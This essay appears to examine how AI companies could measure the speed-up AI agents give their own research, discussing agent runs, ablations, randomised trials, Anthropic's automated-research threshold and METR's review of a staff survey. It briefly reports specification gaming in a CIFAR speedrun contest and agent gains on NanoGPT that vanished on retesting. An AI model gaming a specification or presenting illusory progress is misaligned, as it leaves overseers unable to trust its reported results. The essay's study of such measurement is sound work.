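InnovationEval gave the agents the same problem that the human authors had solved, but it did not give a human team the same 3,000 GPU-hours. It also compared the agents with a success that Epoch AI had picked after the fact. Other human teams may have worked on similar problems and found nothing worth publishing. This selection favours people, whereas the selection in Anthropic's study favoured the agents. The tasks also differed, since Anthropic's agents could test an idea in half an hour and did not have to invent anything new. The two results are compatible if agents are good at searching among known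 methods and poor at finding new ones.

### Running the same project many times

A company can restart an AI agent on a finished project with an empty memory, whereas a person would remember the answer. The company can therefore measure how much results vary by chance and change one part of the treatment at a time. Prime Intellect, for instance, starts each of its autonomous runs on a training problem with the same code, rulebook and opening message, and tells the agent never to ask for input.

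Chen and colleagues tested whether human guidance helps by starting 30 runs from a human idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed similarly. A comparison of this size would usually detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so human ideas could still have a smaller benefit. The test was also narrow, because people chose only the starting point and the agents in both groups read the same survey of earlier research.

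Repeated runs are less informative than the same number of independent researchers. In Anthropic's study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy relied on the same basic approach. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar pattern in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Two models improved on their starting point by about 23%, mostly because every run shortened the training schedule. Both considered starting training on smaller images, an idea that later helped Fable set a record, but neither tried it, and they might not have done so in a hundred more runs.

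More runs of one project also provide no evidence about other projects, and they can take a lot of compute. At InnovationEval's budget, 30 runs in each of two groups would take 180,000 GPU-hours. The company would usually learn more by running 20 different projects three times each.

### Retraining without the AI-found improvements

A company can also start from a finished model and work out how much the agents' discoveries improved it. In this method, called ablation, the company retrains the model without one of the improvements and measures how much performance falls, or how much more compute it needs to reach the same performance. Testing ten improvements takes at least 11 training runs, one with all ten and ten that each leave one out, and more if their effects overlap.

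The method shows when apparent improvements aren't real. When METR retested the final code from its NanoGPT runs, the progress that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to have made disappeared. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had made real gains, though METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

But an ablation does not show what people would have found if they had not had agents. Here is an invented example:

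| Training method | Compute needed for the same performance |
|---|---|
| Current method | 100 |
| Current method without the AI-found improvements | 150 |
| Method that researchers would have developed without agents | 120 |

The ablation compares the first two rows and gives a factor of 1.5 for the agents' work. The agents made training only 1.2 times as efficient (120 / 100), because researchers would have found some of the same improvements, or others just as good, without them. In the image-classifier contest, an ablation would count the large gain from shortening the schedule as the models' contribution, though an engineer could probably have found that change in an afternoon. If the researchers would have reached 90 on their own, the agents would have left training less efficient than it would have been without them, and the ablation would still give 1.5.

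Retraining cannot supply the third row, because that row depends on how people would have spent their time. Estimating it requires a control team that starts from the same code and works over the same months without agents. An ablation could also overstate the agents' contribution if researchers later built their own improvements on top of an AI-found one, because removing the AI-found improvement would break theirs as well.

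### Questions that remain answerable

Some narrower quantities can be measured without imagining the company without AI, such as the compute that people and agents each need to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared the two on eight research problems. The person or model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. In the models' runs, a fixed coding agent did the programming so that coding skill would not affect the models' scores. Each model had a budget of 40 hours on an H100 chip. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the level of the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run.

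The estimated rate of progress still depends on the choice of measure. The best models' advantage has doubled every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by the compute needed, but performance measured by final score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speedup. Slowing progress towards the end of a task could explain the difference, as in METR's fixed-task pilot.

A comparison can also show how much a company should spend on agents before it switches to people. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement. Agents do better only on smaller budgets. For NanoGPT, METR estimated that people cost very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement and that the agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

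The company should switch from agents to people before it reaches the horizon. Suppose spending x thousand dollars on agents improves a program by 2 × (1 − e^(−x)) percent, while people improve it by 1% for every $2,500. The horizon is about $5,000, but after the first $1,600, each additional dollar achieves more if spent on people. By then the agents have produced a 1.6% improvement that would have cost $4,000 in human labour, so the company has saved $2,400.

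An AI company could estimate the same kind of return for its own compute:

Δ = ∂V/∂C(agents) − ∂V/∂C(people)

V is the value of the research, and each term is the gain from one more unit of compute given to agents or to human-led experiments. The company could set aside 40 blocks of 1,000 GPU-hours and randomly assign half to agent-led projects and half to human-led ones. Nobody would have to give up AI, and the protocol would state what each project receives. The company should also record how many hours people spend on each kind of project, since extra compute does little for a researcher who has no time to run experiments.

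Δ shows where the next chip should go, but it doesn't measure how much agents contribute in total. If the company already divides its compute well, the two returns will be about equal and Δ will be close to zero, even if agents do most of the research. To learn more about agents' total contribution, the company could give randomly chosen agent projects half, a quarter or none of their usual compute, move the rest to human-led work, and measure how much research it loses at each step.

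## Whether an AI company could run a credible trial

As of December 5, 2026, no company that trains frontier AI models appears to have published a randomised or staggered trial of AI tools on its own research teams. The closest is the Google trial by Paradis and colleagues, which gave 96 software engineers a single assigned task. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of an interview study, discusses 16 studies of AI's effect on people's performance. Researchers on three of them did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons.

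An AI company can run such a trial on itself, but it will have a harder time convincing outsiders of the result because it has a stake in the answer.

### Reasons to want a high figure or a low one

A high uplift figure may impress investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's October prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that rivals will win if the company fails to do so. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. A trial that found an uplift near 1 would make that plan harder to justify to investors.

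A low figure may spare Anthropic extra safety work, because it has tied some of its safety plans to how much AI speeds up its progress. A low figure may also give regulators less reason to act. But a company can also have political reasons to want a high figure. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would support that call.

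Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that the company always wants a high figure, and a company has plenty of room to choose which estimate to report. Suppose AI raises research output by a factor of 1.5, and a trial measures this in five equally good ways, each with an independent standard error of 0.2 log points. On average, the highest of the five estimates will be about 1.9 and the lowest about 1.2. The company could publish either one without falsifying anything.

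### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took its current form on July 8. The policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

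- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

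Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling that rate would give a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in one year. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, they must improve three times as fast as before. In a trial with fixed compute quotas, teams with AI would need to produce about three times as much research as teams without it for AI alone to explain the doubling. If they produced only 1.5 times as much, AI would have raised the overall rate by 25%, and something else would have to explain most of any doubling.

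Anthropic does not need a trial to meet the threshold, because the second condition requires only a plausible link to automation. A trial would matter more to outsiders who want to know whether the link is real.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's stock-market filing. In the original, dated October 26, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed an acceleration in this way before. On November 6, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic wrote that it had, basing this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current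 ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated November 9 and concludes, with some uncertainty, that the model does not meet the threshold.

A company that bases its determination on expectations can act before slow-moving benchmarks confirm a trend, but outsiders can hardly check the determination. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. A trial can't test models that don't exist yet, but it could show whether each new model adds more to research progress than the last, which is roughly what a forecast of growing acceleration implies.

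Anthropic was evidently willing to declare the threshold met, though this does not oblige it to slow down. At this point it plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment more systematically, and get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. The policy guarantees a full external review only when a risk report both covers a model that crosses the threshold and omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Since Anthropic based its determination on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model would trigger that review.

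### What outside review caught in a staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published that May, found several faults in the survey.

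The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced a unanimous result in Anthropic's favour. Staff also read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and the table with the key question had a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

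Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, and reported that on reflection none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but because Anthropic followed up only with those five, anyone who had underrated the model by misreading the question kept their answer.

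One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. It expected the company to correct its report. METR also found a gap in the argument, because AI could dramatically speed up research long before it replaced every researcher.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research. The review caught a reporting error and some loaded questions, but it could not fix the survey's weaknesses. If METR had seen the questions before Anthropic sent them out, Anthropic could easily have included a wider range of answers.

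The terms of the review also affect how far outsiders can trust the next one. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. In METR's later assessment of Anthropic's pace, the company could redact non-public information and did so heavily, but METR was free to disclose that it had done so. According to Chan and Huamani, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and tokens from AI companies. An evaluator can't do its work without access, so it still has a reason to avoid offending a company.

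### Trials that outlast the models they test

METR started its review on March 6 and sent Anthropic the final versions on April 27. By then, Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Trials with people usually take longer than this review did.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025. AI brought no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks. In a post published by METR, one of the trial's organisers recalls that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. AI companies typically plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after finishing it.

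The organiser suggests running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps two a year, instead of trying to fit one into each release. Companies would keep using quick tests for every model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. The organiser's trial took a team of four more than a year, which was a bigger obstacle than its $1.9 million cost, a figure comparable to that of leading biology benchmarks. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap.

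The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble. One noticed during planning that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, and the version the team had first tried was no longer available. An update does the most harm if it reaches some participants before others, because people in the same group then receive different treatments. The interviewees wanted AI companies to guarantee fixed model versions for the length of a study. An AI company that runs its own trial can keep the old version available.

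Another interviewee thought researchers were missing an opportunity in phased rollouts, where varying who gets a product first adds little expense.

### A protocol that a company could follow

A company with 20 research teams could repeat these steps whenever it has a new model for internal use:

1. The company gives an outside evaluator a list of eligible teams, with records of their past output.
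2. The evaluator randomly chooses ten teams to get the model at once. The other ten keep a fixed version of the old model for a month.
3. Every team keeps the same compute quota as before, including the compute that its agents use.
4. Output records go directly to the evaluator, and graders score each team's write-ups without knowing which model it had.
5. The evaluator follows an analysis plan registered before the first draw, and publishes the estimate with its interval, whatever the result.

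A single round of the trial would be very imprecise, so repeating it matters. Suppose the teams' log output has a standard deviation of 0.53 in any month, and lasting differences between teams account for half of the variance. After six releases, the company would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting an average gain of 20% per model. If all six models brought that gain, together they would triple output, but the 95% interval for their combined effect would run from a factor of about 1.2 to 7.5. The company could therefore establish that new models help long before it could establish whether AI has tripled research output. Having a few teams keep a much older model for longer would answer the second question more directly, but the company would have to give up more to do it.

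The company will probably leave out the people training its next model, because their work can't be delayed. It should name these exclusions before teams are randomly assigned, and the evaluator should report how much of the company's research they represent. Exemptions granted after assignment are a bigger problem, because managers will request them for the teams that expect to gain most from the tools. The evaluator should keep those teams in the groups it assigned them to.

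Fixed quotas are also easy to break, since a manager with an urgent experiment can lend a team extra chips. To detect this, the evaluator would need the company's chip-allocation records, which are among its most sensitive data. If an outside party holds the records, the company can't quietly drop an awkward team, but the records may already have been incomplete when they left the company's servers. The evaluator could check a sample of them against other evidence, such as the code or interviews with the team. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

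The company could register its plan without making it public by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the plan. When the evaluator later reveals the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A dishonest company could register five plans and reveal only the one that suited it, so the evaluator should also publish how many plans and trials there were.

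Secrecy also makes hidden grading difficult. The people best able to judge frontier research mostly work for the company or its competitors. Employees know the projects and may guess which team wrote what. Many will also own shares in the company. Former researchers or academics bound by confidentiality agreements would be more independent, but they may miss what makes a result valuable to the company.

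The company gives up the most control when it publishes. It could keep the projects, teams and model details secret and still disclose the number of teams, the outcome measure, which models it compared, how many results were missing, and the interval. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as removing information that could speed up other AI companies, and a single ratio would do little to speed them up. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that a contract can secure the right to publish, though researchers who depend on a company for access may struggle to negotiate one. The two sides should sign the contract before the trial, when neither knows whether the result will be welcome.

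Readers would still have to trust the evaluator, since they could not see the underlying data. But they would need much less trust than readers of Toner-Rodgers's disavowed study, who had to rely on a single author and an unnamed company.

### Whether current audit rules reach such measurements

Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The agreement carries out the voluntary White House accord of September 29. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The published terms do not appear to mention measuring how much AI speeds up research, though the standards could still add it.

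Illinois goes further by requiring large AI companies to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law does not appear to require a trial of AI tools either. But if auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they might ask Anthropic what evidence it had for its determination, since its framework contains the threshold.

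Auditors examine records that a company already has. If every team received a new model on the same day, an auditor cannot create a control group two years later. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside check roughly once a year on whether the company has followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover the substance of its conclusions. Audits would be useful here only if a regulator or the company required good records and random delays in teams' access to new models in advance. A modest rule could require companies to record when each team gets each model, and why.

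### Whether cheaper evidence is enough

There is a reasonable case against running trials at all. They are slow and imprecise, they hold back some of the company's best researchers, and the models they test are soon obsolete. METR reached its conclusion about Anthropic's pace without a trial. When it reviewed the February risk report, it advised tracking acceleration by improving the surveys, following algorithmic efficiency over time and recording spending on research. All of this would cost a company less than a control group. Anthropic has already declared its threshold met, so a trial would come too late to affect that decision.

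The cheaper measures, however, don't reliably show what researchers would have achieved without the new models. Algorithmic efficiency can show only that progress has sped up, and spending records can only rule out some explanations. Surveys ask researchers directly, but the answers have ranged from below 2 at OpenAI to 4 at Anthropic, and better wording won't help if people can't tell how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic still has to decide, for example, how quickly to tighten security, and other companies have yet to decide whether AI is accelerating them at all.

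The company would also lose far less output by randomly delaying teams' access to AI than by withholding it altogether, and it would lose some of that output anyway if it could not supply every team on the first day.

The company could also use a trial to check its surveys, by asking everyone in the trial how much the new model has sped them up and comparing their answers with the measured effect. If people reported a gain of 1.6x and the trial found 1.2x, they would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6 on a log scale. If the same exaggeration applied to Anthropic's March poll, the median answer of 4x would correspond to an uplift of about 1.7x. But people may misjudge a comparison with no AI differently from a comparison with last month's model, so the company would need to repeat the check with older models before relying on this correction.
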